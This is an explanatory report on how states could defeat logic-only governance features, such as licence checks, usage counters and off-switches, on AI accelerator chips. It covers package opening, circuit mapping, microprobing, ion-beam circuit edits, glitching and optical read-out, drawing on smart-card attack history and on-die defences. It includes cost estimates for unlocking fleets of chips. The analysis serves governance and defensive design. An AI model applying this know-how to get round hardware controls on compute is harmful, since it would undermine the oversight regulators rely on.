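# Invasive physical attacks on AI chip governance features built only in logic

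## Governance features built only in logic, and the tools that open a chip

An AI accelerator is a computer chip designed for the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. A frontier developer may use more than 100,000 of them at once. Very few companies can design or manufacture these chips, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy code or data. Much of the writing on AI governance therefore treats the chip as a place where rules could be enforced. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a function built into AI hardware that serves such a policy goal. Proposed mechanisms would count the computation a chip performs, determine its location, limit which other chips it can connect to, or switch it off when a regulator declines to renew its permission to run.

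A logic-only feature is a governance function built from standard transistors and wiring, with no special packaging, sensors or manufacturing steps. Usage counters, licence checks, identity keys and off-switches can all be built this way. These features are vulnerable because whoever owns the chip can open it, and a state that owns many chips can ruin some of them while it learns how.

Governance features built only in logic are attractive because they fit the way companies already design and make chips. Designers assemble much of a modern chip from ready-made blocks of circuitry, and a governance feature can be one more block. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sketches a licence-checking block of fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion, so even 10,000 copies of the block would take up only about half a percent of it. *Secure, Governable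 Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) interprets Nvidia's public documentation as suggesting that the H100 could support a basic licensing scheme with no new hardware.

Physical protection is much harder to fit than features built only in logic, which avoid its demands on chip area, performance and cooling. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting circuit designs, reports that almost all existing defences against probing take more chip area and performance than most high-end processors can spare. A sealed enclosure must let out the heat of a chip that can draw more than a kilowatt.

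Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that a change to the silicon would take one to four years to reach all the leading accelerator designs. They estimate that older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacing a feature that turned out to be weak would take about as long.

### What the feature depends on

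A logic-only feature relies on a secret key, on a stored value, or on circuitry that nobody has altered. Most rely on some mixture.

A chip identifies itself by signing messages with a private cryptographic key that it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an attacker extracts the private key, any computer can use it to produce the same signatures, and a regulator cannot tell them from the chip's own. This identification is therefore reliable only while the key stays inside the die, the piece of silicon in the chip's package that carries the circuits.

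A stored value may need protection from tampering even if it is not secret. A licence, for example, is a cryptographically authenticated message that permits a chip to run for a set time or amount of work, and it does little to limit use if the owner can use it twice. In the scheme that O’Gara and colleagues describe, each new licence carries a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects any number lower than the most recent one it has used. The chip therefore needs a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only go up. An attacker can defeat the counter without reading it, by winding it back or stopping it from increasing. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a standard textbook on security engineering, describes a similar attack on early chip cards that drew the voltage for writing their memory through a separate contact. Cardholders covered the contact with sticky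 tape so that the card could no longer record what they had spent, and some payphone cards gave unlimited calls.

An attacker can also alter the circuitry. Every check ends in a signal that means "run" or "stop", and an attacker who can cut the wire carrying that signal and tie the far end permanently to "run" can bypass the check, however strong its cryptography. Petrie's off-switch stores only a public key, so there is no secret to steal, and it uses a random number generated for each request instead of a permanent counter. But it still assumes that the circuits stay as designed. The licensing scheme with numbered licences assumes more, namely that nobody can swap its public key, change its device number, turn back its counter or tamper with the meter that records use.

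### A state with a laboratory

Chipmakers run failure-analysis laboratories to find out why a chip does not work. The staff open packages, trace wires, measure signals and sometimes repair a circuit to confirm a diagnosis. They can use the same methods on a working chip that a governance feature has locked. A state that holds the chips can buy or borrow such a laboratory, staff it for years and destroy samples until an attack succeeds.

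In 1991, IBM proposed a scale that ranked attackers by their means, from clever outsiders through knowledgeable insiders to funded organisations, which can assemble specialist teams and use the most advanced tools. Anderson considers the scale dated because clever outsiders can now rent the equipment that once set funded organisations apart. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposes a newer scale for AI chips, with states at the top as the actors who can realistically carry out every technique described below. According to CNAS, commercial versions of these security features typically do not account for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

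Whether a state is willing to cheat openly matters as much as its equipment. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne argue that the type of adversary depends on the feature's purpose. If the chips verify that a state is keeping to a treaty, the state is a covert adversary by definition, because once it defects openly there is nothing left to verify. It might assign hundreds of specialists, but inspections, foreign intelligence services and its own potential whistleblowers all constrain it. If the chips are meant to enforce the treaty by refusing to work after a breach, the state may well be overt. It can then assign thousands of experts and take its time modifying its chips.

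A governance feature built only in logic does little to help an inspector detect covert physical attacks. Tamper-evident hardware is designed to show traces of tampering that an inspector can find, and tamper-responsive hardware erases secrets or disables the device when it detects an attack. A logic-only feature has no sensors to detect tampering. An altered die does carry physical marks, but someone has to open the chip and know where to look to find them.

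The number of chips the state has to defeat also varies with its goal. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data might take a single compromised device, while escaping a licensing rule might take thousands or millions. A laboratory that spends three months defeating one chip and destroys four others in the process might have all it needs to steal the data, but it would have made little progress toward escaping a licensing rule unless what it learned makes the next chip easier to defeat.

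### Opening the package and mapping the circuit

Work on the die begins with decapsulation, which means removing the package to expose the die. For small chips in plastic this is routine chemistry, and Anderson refers readers to standard works on semiconductor testing. A large processor usually sits with its front side, which carries the wiring layers, facing the circuit board, so lifting off the lid exposes the bare silicon of the back side. An accelerator also shares its package with stacks of memory, and exposing one component without harming the others takes care. If decapsulation goes well, it destroys only the package and the chip still runs. The damage may still matter to a covert adversary, because an inspector can see an open package unless the laboratory reseals it convincingly.

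Delayering destroys the chip completely. The laboratory removes the die's layers one at a time and images each, usually with an electron microscope, and software reconstructs the circuit from the images. The resulting map applies to every chip of that design. Anderson reports that Chinese reverse-engineering firms charged about 30 cents a gate around 2020, a gate being a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation. At that rate, a typical smart card of 100,000 gates costs $30,000 to reverse-engineer. An H100 is many thousands of times larger, but an attacker who wants to defeat one licence check only needs to find and understand the circuits around it, which is a much smaller job than understanding the whole chip. Attackers can rent the equipment and buy the software, but skilled people are scarce, according to Anderson.

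Delayering can also recover stored data when the data take a visible physical form. Chips often keep keys and settings in antifuses, one-time programmable memory cells in which a high-voltage pulse creates a permanent connection. Anderson notes that a laboratory can strip a chip down and read such cells directly, but that the method is of limited interest when every device has its own key, because extracting the key destroys the device. That reasoning holds for a licence check, since a destroyed accelerator cannot run any computations. It is less reassuring when the key is used to sign reports, because a state could use a destroyed chip's key to sign false statements about how the chip had been used, for as long as inspectors believed it was still in its rack.

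### Touching and rewiring a live chip

Microprobing means making electrical contact with wires inside a chip to read or force their signals. The basic tool is a probing station, a microscope fitted with very fine needles on precision arms. The industry uses these stations to test production samples, and second-hand ones come up for sale. Anderson writes that if a chip runs a common cipher without masking the computation, an attacker can reconstruct the key from a recording of a single line of the chip's internal data bus.

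On a modern processor, the difficulty is reaching the wire. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, an overview written before 22-nanometre chips arrived, already called it virtually impossible to reach transistor signals from the front side, through ten or more layers of metal. Access from the back was nearly as hard. AI accelerators now use much finer processes. Laboratories get round the problem by building a contact pad that a needle can land on, which requires another machine. *Defense-in-Depth* stresses that the attack takes many steps (finding the target, cutting down to it, depositing a contact and extracting the data) and criticises existing defences, such as the active shields on smart cards, for obstructing only the cutting.

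A probed chip normally still works, but only on a bench with needles resting on it, so nobody could install it in a server. An attacker can therefore use microprobing to steal a key or watch how a check behaves, but it is close to useless for putting ten thousand accelerators back into service.

Another machine, the focused ion beam (FIB), cuts and deposits material on a die at nanometre scale. An operator can use it to perform a circuit edit, which means cutting or joining wires on a finished chip. Of the four techniques, this one most directly threatens a licence check, because it produces a working chip with different logic. The industry developed circuit editing so that engineers could repair a few samples of a faulty new design by hand and confirm the fix before paying for new wafers. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, describes the routine at the equipment maker Thermo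 Fisher Scientific. The operator uncovers the internal wiring, changes the connections and reseals the surface, leaving a device with revised functions. Akerson also warns newcomers that even experts sometimes fail.

Petrie doubts that the method works on AI accelerators, because their features are smaller than the most common FIB tools can resolve. Commercial practice suggests that it does. *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), a note from EAG Laboratories, which sells the service, reports successful edits on 7-nanometre chips with the same gallium beam that Petrie's objection concerns. EAG says that an edit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes hours, and that it can repeat a proven edit on hundreds of further devices. *Meeting Current and Future Challenges on Advanced Circuit Edit Technologies* (Vaghayenegar, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2024) presents tools for 5- and 3-nanometre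 products. Both sources come from vendors with a commercial interest in these claims, but their customers are chipmakers, who would soon notice if the edits failed.

EAG's note contains two reservations that favour the defender. Its operators normally navigate using the designer's layout files, which a hostile state does not have and must replace with a map made by delayering the chip. An edit on any process also requires a spot with suitable geometry and clearance, so a designer who expects an attack has some scope to limit such spots. EAG's edited samples were used for demonstrations and engineering tests, which are far less demanding than years at full power in a data centre, so they do not show whether an edited chip would survive that use.

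New chip architectures may make these attacks harder for a while. Some of the latest designs deliver power through the back of the die, the side from which laboratories now prefer to work, and Vaghayenegar and colleagues list this among the new challenges for circuit editing. Norum, Cezza and colleagues at Intel report that it also makes probing harder, and they describe a new workflow to deal with it. Later obstacles are likely to prompt new tools too, because chipmakers have to be able to debug their own products and will pay for tools that let them do so. A state can then try to acquire those tools.

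### Attacks that leave the die intact

Two other families of attack never touch the silicon. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply, timed so that a security check passes something it should reject. Petrie and Aarne call it the most common physical attack on secure boot, the mechanism meant to restrict a chip to software its maker has signed. In side-channel measurement, the attacker records the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the data it handles. Enough recordings can reveal a key. According to Anderson, every smart card on the market proved highly vulnerable when Paul Kocher announced an efficient version of this attack in 1998.

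Glitching and side-channel attacks need far cheaper equipment than a focused ion beam (FIB), and neither leaves a cut wire for an inspector to find, so a covert adversary would try them first. Designers can defend against them in logic to a fair extent, with circuits that detect glitches or computations whose timing does not depend on the key. Ansari cautions that these protections take up chip area and design effort that governance proposals tend not to account for. They are also less effective against an ion beam, because its operator can cut the protective circuits themselves.

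In practice, attackers combine these families of attack. A laboratory may open and map a few chips to learn where a check sits and when it runs, then use a well-aimed glitch to defeat the check on the rest. It does the expensive invasive work only once and can then repeat the cheap glitch on thousands of chips.

### The price of unlocking a fleet

Whether an invasive attack threatens a governance scheme depends on the total cost of attacking all the chips a state wants to use. Ansari holds that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. Petrie made a weaker claim in 2024, that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. Neither estimates the cost. According to Petrie and Aarne, the answer would depend on the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and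 cost of each modification. A short formula can combine most of these into a cost estimate.

Suppose a state wants N working, unlocked chips. It spends F once on research, which covers the samples it destroys, the map of the circuit and the trial edits. Each attempt on a chip then costs c, and a share y of the chips survives, unlocked and in working order. To end up with N good chips the state must attempt N/y of them. The difference, N/y − N, or N(1−y)/y, is the number it ruins, and each of those costs the price of a chip, P. Hence:

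cost = F + N·c/y + N·P·(1−y)/y

The first example uses N = 10,000, the scale at which Petrie sets the security goal for the off-switch. It sets c at $1,000, which is within EAG's range for an edit and matches ten hours of FIB rental at Anderson's rate of roughly $100 an hour. The other values are assumptions: F = $50 million, y = 0.9 and P = $30,000. Akerson's warning justifies a y below 1, but nobody has published a success rate for accelerators. With these values, the state makes about 11,100 attempts for $11 million and ruins about 1,100 chips worth $33 million. Including the research, the total is about $94 million, or $9,400 for each working chip.

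That adds just under a third to the price of a $30,000 chip. A state that cannot legally buy unlocked accelerators at any price would probably pay it, so Ansari's claim fails with these numbers, though it could still hold with others. Each later row of the table changes one assumption of the first example and keeps P at $30,000.

| Case | N | F | c | y | Total cost | Per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
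| First example | 10,000 | $50 million | $1,000 | 0.9 | $94 million | $9,400 |
| Half the chips die | 10,000 | $50 million | $1,000 | 0.5 | $370 million | $37,000 |
| Each attempt costs 20 times as much | 10,000 | $50 million | $20,000 | 0.9 | $306 million | $30,600 |
| Research costs $1 billion | 10,000 | $1 billion | $1,000 | 0.9 | $1.04 billion | $104,000 |
| Ten times as many chips | 100,000 | $50 million | $1,000 | 0.9 | $494 million | $4,900 |

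Because accelerators are so expensive, the survival rate, y, affects the total cost of the attack more than the cost of the work on each chip, c. If half the chips die, the state loses one for every one it keeps, and the attack costs more than the surviving chips are worth on the open market. A defence that makes edits risky, for instance by packing the licence check tightly among circuits the chip needs to function, lowers y. A defence that requires more edits per chip raises c and lowers y. Expensive research looks like a strong barrier at 10,000 chips but weakens as the fleet grows, since even $1 billion spread over a million chips adds only $1,000 to each.

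Besides money, the attacker needs machine time and skilled labor. At ten hours an attempt, the first example needs about 111,000 machine-hours, which would keep thirteen FIBs running around the clock for a year, with skilled operators on every shift. An overt adversary can plan for this, but a covert one must also hide the work and account for 1,100 missing accelerators when inspectors count the chips.

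The calculation so far assumes that the state pays c again for every chip. That assumption fails under a class break, an attack that opens every chip of a type at little further cost once someone has found it. Anderson's standard example is pay-television cards, which often shared one universal key, so a pirate who extracted it from a single card could make any number of counterfeits, whereas breaking a bank card exposes only that customer's account. An accelerator is vulnerable in the same way if its governance feature relies on a secret common to all chips, or if the map from delayering reveals a flaw that software can exploit. Finding the secret or flaw may require the laboratory's most delicate techniques and destroy dozens of chips, but after that each further chip costs about as much as a software update and almost none are destroyed. In the formula, c goes to zero and y goes to 1,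 so the last two terms vanish and only F is left. The $50 million in the first example is then $5,000 a chip for 10,000 chips, or $50 a chip for a million.

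## Smart-card chips: shields, probes and attacks from the back

A smart card is a plastic card containing a single-chip computer, at most about 25 square millimetres in area, that stores keys and computes with them without revealing them. Phone networks, banks and broadcasters have handed out billions of these chips, some to people with strong reasons to cheat. Attackers have published much of what they did to smart cards, but there is no comparable record for AI accelerators.

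Pay-television cards drew the most determined attackers. Broadcasters gave each subscriber a card that unscrambled the channels they had paid for, and forged cards sold well wherever the real ones were unavailable. Anderson traces the boom in forgeries to 1993, when British satellite broadcasts of *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had been watching for free, were encrypted, and nobody in Germany could buy access legally. A state that export controls prevent from buying AI accelerators has a similar motive and far more money.

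### Needles on unshielded cards

The first generations of smart cards relied on small size and obscurity for protection. In their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note*, Anderson and Markus Kuhn found little on cards of the time to prevent direct access to the silicon. They exposed a card's processor and kept it fully working, using $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy, and several undergraduates reported doing the same. One vendor's marketing director had said the protection was lacking because customers weren't asking for anything more sophisticated.

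With the die exposed, the attacker could start microprobing. The usual target was the bus, the wires that carry everything the card works on between memory and processor. In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), Kömmerling and Kuhn put the price of a complete probing workstation at tens of thousands of dollars, or less than $10,000 for a patient buyer of second-hand parts. The work took hours or weeks. They reported that attackers had reverse-engineered almost every type of card processor in European pay television since about 1994.

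Listening to the bus reveals only what the card reads, so broadcasters stored spare keys that the card would not read until a broadcast message activated them. Attackers responded by disabling a small part of the processor, which made it step through the whole memory and put everything on the bus, including the spare keys. No software defence could help, because the processor was no longer running the software. A licence check implemented only in firmware on an accelerator would have the same weakness.

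Kömmerling and Kuhn repeatedly saw pirates use what they had learned from opening cards to develop non-invasive attacks that took seconds on each further card.

### The active shield

An active shield is a mesh of monitored wires over a chip that raises an alarm when an attacker cuts or bridges them. According to Anderson, STMicroelectronics introduced the first one in 1995. It was a single line that zigzagged across the top metal layer between grounded lines. If the line was broken or shorted, the chip detected the damage as soon as it had power and overwrote its keys.

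The shield stopped cheap attacks with needles and lasers. An attacker now had to drill between the mesh lines or cut and reroute them, and both require a focused ion beam (FIB) machine. This was a real obstacle in 1996, when Anderson and Kuhn put the price of a FIB at several million dollars, although pirates were already renting time on them. Three years later, Kömmerling and Kuhn reported that a modern FIB cost less than half a million dollars, that more than a hundred organisations owned one, and that many companies rented them out for a few hundred dollars an hour.

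The early shields also had design flaws. On one card, Kömmerling and Kuhn found that the bus ran several micrometres past the edge of the mesh, where an attacker could reach it. Some mesh lines were dead ends that could be cut without interrupting anything. They thought the worst flaw was that a breach often only set a warning flag and relied on software to erase the keys. By then the attacker had usually crippled the processor.

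Better engineering could fix all of these, but not the lack of a battery. Erasing a key takes power, and a smart card has none until someone puts it in a reader, so an attacker can disable the alarm while the chip is unpowered and then switch it on. For this reason Kömmerling and Kuhn saw "no really effective short-term protection" for cards against a carefully planned FIB attack. They thought erasure worked well in larger security modules, which have room for a battery. An accelerator is far larger than a smart card, but if its governance feature is built only in logic, it has the same weakness, because the owner controls the power supply.

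### Six months on an Infineon controller

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky presented the best-known attack on a shielded chip at the Black Hat security conference. Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist who ran the small Californian consultancy Flylogic, had opened a controller from Infineon's SLE 66 family. Infineon sold versions of it as trusted platform modules (TPMs), the security chips in computers that hold encryption keys and help check which software has started. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* quoted an estimate that as many as 100 million computers contained a TPM, counting those from all manufacturers. Other chips in the family were used in satellite television equipment and in Microsoft's Xbox 360, where they helped block unlicensed accessories.

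The TPM chip had a mesh over its front side, light sensors and encrypted memory. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) explains that the processing core still had to receive its instructions unencrypted, so Tarnovsky targeted it. He stripped sacrificial chips layer by layer to map them, worked out how to bridge the mesh so that its circuits stayed complete, opened holes beneath the bridges and placed a needle on the bus. He recovered almost all of the TPM's code and said he could read every key on the chip. He also read out licensing chips of the kind used in the Xbox.

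Accounts of the effort differ. GCN reports six months of work and a commercial price of about $200,000 for the reverse engineering. *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* (2010), a blog's copy of a report by the news site The H, gives $200,000 as the cost of the laboratory equipment instead. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports nine months of work, with microscope time at $350 an hour. IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011) says that four of the six months went on obstacles that any chip with features below 200 nanometres would present, such as the electrical load of the needle and the difficulty of cutting metal without causing short circuits, and that analysing the Infineon chip itself took about two months. IOActive adds that the same techniques apply to other manufacturers' controllers.

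Dmitry Nedospasov, a Berlin researcher who worked with Tarnovsky, told the 2013 congress of the German hackers' association CCC that Tarnovsky had destroyed roughly 80 chips before the attack first succeeded. After that, by Tarnovsky's account, each further chip took six or seven hours.

In the cost formula for unlocking a fleet, these figures give a research cost, F, of around $200,000 and a cost per attempt, c, of a little over $2,000 (six or seven hours at Wilson's rate). Tarnovsky bought his practice chips for pennies. Eighty accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $2.4 million, still a small part of the $50 million research budget assumed earlier. The dollar amounts do not carry over to an accelerator, because the Infineon chip, according to IOActive, had only three metal layers under its shield and descended from a 600-nanometre design of about 1998. The gap in cost between the first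 chip and the next is more likely to carry over, because Tarnovsky spent most of his time learning.

Tarnovsky said that Infineon had at first called his attack impossible. Peter Laackmann, a security manager at the company, denied this and told The H's German sister publication that Infineon's own researchers had apparently carried out such an attack long before. Another Infineon executive, Joerg Borchert, told CBS News that the risk was manageable because the attacker only gets into one computer. That is a fair answer for a stolen laptop, but a weaker one if a state wants the identity keys of its own accelerators so that it can forge their reports. At six and a half hours per key, extracting 10,000 keys would take 65,000 machine-hours, or seven or eight machines running continuously for about a year.

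IOActive also lists as a weakness that the chip imposed no penalty when someone opened the shield, but GCN reports that breaking the mesh would disable the chip. Both can be true if the chip stopped working and kept its keys.

### In through the back

A shield protects only the front of the chip. The transistors lie beneath the wiring, on the surface of the silicon, with only more silicon behind them. In *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, Helfmeier, Nedospasov, Tarnovsky and colleagues (2013) attacked chips from the back.

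In his CCC talk on the group's work, Nedospasov said that manufacturers added about three layers of metal to the front of their most secure cards and did nothing to protect the back. The researchers ground away most of the silicon, used a FIB to dig down to a signal wire in what he remembered as the third metal layer, and brought the signal out to a pad where a needle could reach it. Their first attempt shorted two wires together, so they used the FIB to separate them. Nedospasov said that a chip still ran after losing 99 percent of its thickness, which answered a common objection from reviewers.

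On another chip, an ordinary microcontroller, the group changed the configuration bits, the stored settings that determine how the chip behaves. For AI governance this is more troubling than the stolen signal, because "this chip needs a licence" may be just such a setting. (The settings in question were not antifuses, which an attack on a cheaper chip has since shown to be readable.)

Nedospasov described a ten-year-old FIB with a broken positioning stage, used on chips that were five to ten years old, and he expected a new machine to cope with newer chips. Infineon's own engineers, Janke and Laackmann, took a similar view in *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe*, a 2013 talk in German on 25 years of attacks on chip cards. They said FIBs could get round conventional shields from either side and work on 22-nanometre chips with ten metal layers.

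The back of the die is also easier to reach on an accelerator, where it lies just under the lid, than on a smart card, where it is usually glued to the contact plate.

The evidence for newer chips is mixed. A research poster, *iPROBE*, calculated how closely a FIB could approach the transistors at 14, 10 and 7 nanometres. It rated all three generations vulnerable wherever a transistor has several fins, the upright ridges of silicon that modern transistors use. The calculation was purely geometric and didn't require keeping a chip working. Van der Biezen (2024), in a Delft thesis supervised partly by the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tried to make contact with the lowest wires through the back of real chips. Each step on its own left the stored data intact, but too few chips survived the procedure for a police laboratory with one suspect's phone to risk it. A state can accept such losses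 if it only wants to learn how a design works, but not if it wants 10,000 working accelerators.

### Reading a chip with light

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker can also read a chip through its back without touching a wire. A laser aimed at a transistor has a slightly different effect depending on whether the transistor is on or off. Transistors also glow faintly when they switch. Engineers use both effects to find faults. Anderson credits the first published laser read-out to Sandia National Laboratories in 1995.

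Anderson describes a successful attack on a chip he had helped to protect. He had advised the chipmaker Actel on the defences of a programmable chip with 130-nanometre features and seven metal layers, and the design team built in countermeasures against every attack they knew. In 2009 his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov obtained its encryption keys by recording the chip's glow with a light detector sold to amateur astronomers.

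In *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues used a laser to attack physical unclonable functions (PUFs), a popular alternative to stored keys. A PUF derives a secret from random manufacturing differences, for instance from the pattern of ones and zeros that a memory shows when it powers up, so there is no key to find while the chip is off. But the pattern has to appear in the memory before the chip can use it, and the laser image of a 180-nanometre microcontroller showed every bit. The researchers concluded that a PUF adds only a layer of obfuscation against an attacker prepared to open the chip.

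Later work moved to newer chips and needed less preparation. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, attacked a 28-nanometre programmable chip that decrypts its own configuration when it starts. They read the decrypted data through the back of the chip without polishing the silicon. They estimated that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the circuit would need less than ten working days. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, used a laser to capture the contents of all of a circuit's registers at one chosen moment on a 60-nanometre chip. Registers are the cells that hold the values a circuit is working on.

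These methods suit a covert adversary because they need not leave a mark on the die. According to the workshop slides *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), invasive attacks leave evidence or destroy the device. Tajik and colleagues, by contrast, did not need to alter the chip.

Optical methods are limited, though, by the width of the laser spot, which is about a micrometre. Even at 28 nanometres the spot covers many transistors at once, and on an accelerator it would cover far more. *Special session* (2021), a review of two decades of back-side attacks, disputes common beliefs about how hard they are on modern chips. Electron beams may eventually replace light where light is too coarse. A project description from the German research funder DFG reports electron-beam probing through the back at 120 nanometres and successful fault-finding at 10 nanometres. The project aimed to find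 out whether an attack would also work at 10 nanometres.

The attacker must also make the chip repeat an operation many times or pause while the laser scans it. This is harder if the chip runs only on its own internal clock. Such a measurement only reads the chip, so it can extract an identity key but cannot turn "stop" into "run". Lasers can also be used for glitching, by flipping bits while a chip operates, and Anderson reports success with this down to 28 nanometres.

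In 2016 Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Chris Woods read memory without using the chip's own circuits. They used an electron microscope from the back of the chip to read the charge in individual cells. Anderson writes that a laboratory can now recover the entire 256K memory of a typical smart card with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. If the designers encrypted that memory, the attacker still has to work out how they did it.

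### Defences on the die

Smart-card designers have tried at least five kinds of on-chip defence. Some need only ordinary logic and could be built into an accelerator today. Others need extra manufacturing steps, so they are not logic-only.

#### Shields

An active shield stops needles and lasers from the front but does not protect the back of the chip. Tarnovsky showed that it adds months to a FIB attack. The shield is ordinary metal, so a factory needs no new process, but it takes up wiring layers that a powerful processor needs for distributing current. Card makers often add layers to make room. Gao, Rahman and colleagues consider the proposed shields and analog sensors either too expensive or too unreliable. In *iPROBE*, they propose moving the shielding inside the chip to guard against probing from both sides. That suits an accelerator better, because only a few of its billions of wires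 carry the licence decision.

#### Sensors and probing detectors

A needle resting on a wire adds electrical load, which slows the signal. IOActive listed this load first among the obstacles that Tarnovsky spent four months on. A probing detector compares the delays of wires that should match and raises an alarm if they differ. The detector is ordinary logic and takes up little space. It won't detect a laser, which adds no load, and an attacker with a FIB can cut the wire that carries the alarm.

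Other sensors watch for light, a missing surface layer or an abnormal clock. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, attackers easily bypassed the first two. Anderson and Kuhn describe a card family whose slow-clock alarm went off so often during normal start-up that the card's operating system stopped using it. Application programmers could turn it back on, but few did. False alarms would be much more expensive on accelerators. If a sensor wrongly disabled each chip only once a century on average, a fleet of 100,000 would still lose 1,000 chips a year, or $30 million at $30,000 each.

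The most useful idea from this period for a logic-only design is a sensor that the chip can't start without. Kömmerling and Kuhn designed a clock alarm that the chip deliberately triggers during its normal start-up. The alarm's signal resets the processor and lets it begin, so the chip never starts if an attacker cuts the alarm out. They expected that bypassing the alarm would take many FIB edits. The design needs no special manufacturing.

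#### Protection for the back

*Backside Shield against Physical Attacks for Secure ICs* (Borel, Deschaseaux and colleagues, 2017) presents a shield for the chip's bare back. Electronic Specifier's *backside shield protects microchips from physical attacks* describes it as a winding metal track between two polymer layers, one of them opaque to infrared. It therefore blocks lasers as well as drilling, and damage to the track typically makes the chip delete its sensitive data. Leti, the French laboratory that developed the shield, used standard packaging processes and expects the added cost to be low, but the shield still requires extra steps after the wafer is finished. The *iPROBE* poster proposes a metal shield on the back, joined to a front shield by vertical connections through the silicon, with a chip-area overhead of 16 percent.

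Both ideas suit a smart card better than an accelerator. A card gives off almost no heat, while an accelerator sheds most of its heat through the surface the polymer would cover. And 16 percent of a top-end die is a lot of expensive silicon. A back-side shield also has the battery problem, because without power it can block light but can't erase anything.

Accelerators have an option that smart cards lack, because their dies often sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that connects them to memory. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) propose building security circuits and sensors into interposers made in a trusted factory, and note that stacked chips can shield one another. They also write that most demonstrated physical attacks on AI language-model systems have used conventional single chips, but that attacks on multi-die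 accelerators are just as realistic. An interposer with its own circuits would be a new part, so this defence also requires more than logic.

#### Encrypted buses

A needle on an encrypted bus records only encrypted data. The chip that Tarnovsky opened encrypted its memory but decrypted everything on the way into the core, and he probed beyond that point. Infineon designed its next family, the SLE 78, to keep data encrypted everywhere, including inside the processor. Infineon (2010) announced the family's certification by Germany's security office in June of that year, four months after the Black Hat talk.

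This is built only in logic, and it blocks the attack that Tarnovsky used. An attacker then has to find a place where readable data still appears, or trick the chip into revealing the encryption. Anderson reports that Skorobogatov revealed the encryption on a car-industry chip in 2017 by feeding wrong instructions onto the bus and working backwards from the results. Encryption also doesn't protect the final "run" or "stop" signal of a licence check.

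#### Splitting secrets into shares

Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner gave probing a mathematical treatment in *Private Circuits* (2003). In their model, the attacker can watch any t wires of a circuit at once, but no more than t. The designer replaces each secret bit x with n bits called shares, chosen at random except that together they add up to x:

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

Here ⊕ is addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Someone who sees all but one of the shares learns nothing, because the missing share is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

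The circuit then has to compute without bringing the shares together. Adding two secrets is easy because the circuit can add them share by share. An AND gate multiplies two secret bits a and b, which requires every product aᵢbⱼ. Combining some of these products directly would reveal information, so the circuit mixes a fresh random bit into the products for each pair of shares. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner proved that with n = 2t + 1 shares, an attacker with t probes learns nothing about the secrets.

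Circuits with this proven protection are much larger. With n shares, one AND gate becomes n² AND gates and 2n(n−1) additions, and needs n(n−1)/2 random bits each time it runs. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn knew of testing laboratories with sets of nine probes. Protection against nine probes takes 19 shares, so a single gate becomes 361 AND gates and 684 additions, with 171 random bits. That is out of the question on a smart card of 100,000 gates, but it might be feasible on an accelerator. If Petrie's licence-checking block of 40,000 transistors grew a thousandfold, it would have 40 million, or 0.05 percent of an H100.

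An attacker can get past this defence by using more than t probes or by changing wires instead of reading them. Krachenfels and colleagues chose their target to demonstrate the first attack. With a snapshot of every register, which amounts to an unlimited number of probes, they recovered full keys from circuits that used shares. The 2003 model does not cover changes to wires. A sequel, *Private Circuits II* (2006), does, but limits how many wires the attacker can tamper with at a time. Shares protect only secrets, so they would help an accelerator that signs reports with a private key, but not Petrie's off-switch, which has no secret to split.

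### How evaluators score an attack

Banks and governments that buy smart cards want evidence that the chips resist attack. Card makers can provide it through the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory examines the product and a national body issues a certificate. The main grade, from EAL1 to EAL7, mostly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory checked the design. Laboratories rate a smart card's resistance to attack separately, using a European guide called *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*. The guide scores each attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment it requires. An attack gets one set of points for the effort of finding it and another for the effort of repeating it, and more points mean a harder attack. To earn the top rating, "high", a chip must have no known workable attack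 that scores below 31.

The table rates Tarnovsky's attack using the scores in the guide's 2019 edition. The rating is an unofficial illustration based on the published accounts.

| Factor | Finding it | Repeating it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | More than a month, then less than a day |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | One expert |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | Assumes public information only |
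| Samples | 2 | 0 | About 80 chips, then one |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 | A FIB, counted as a "bespoke" tool |
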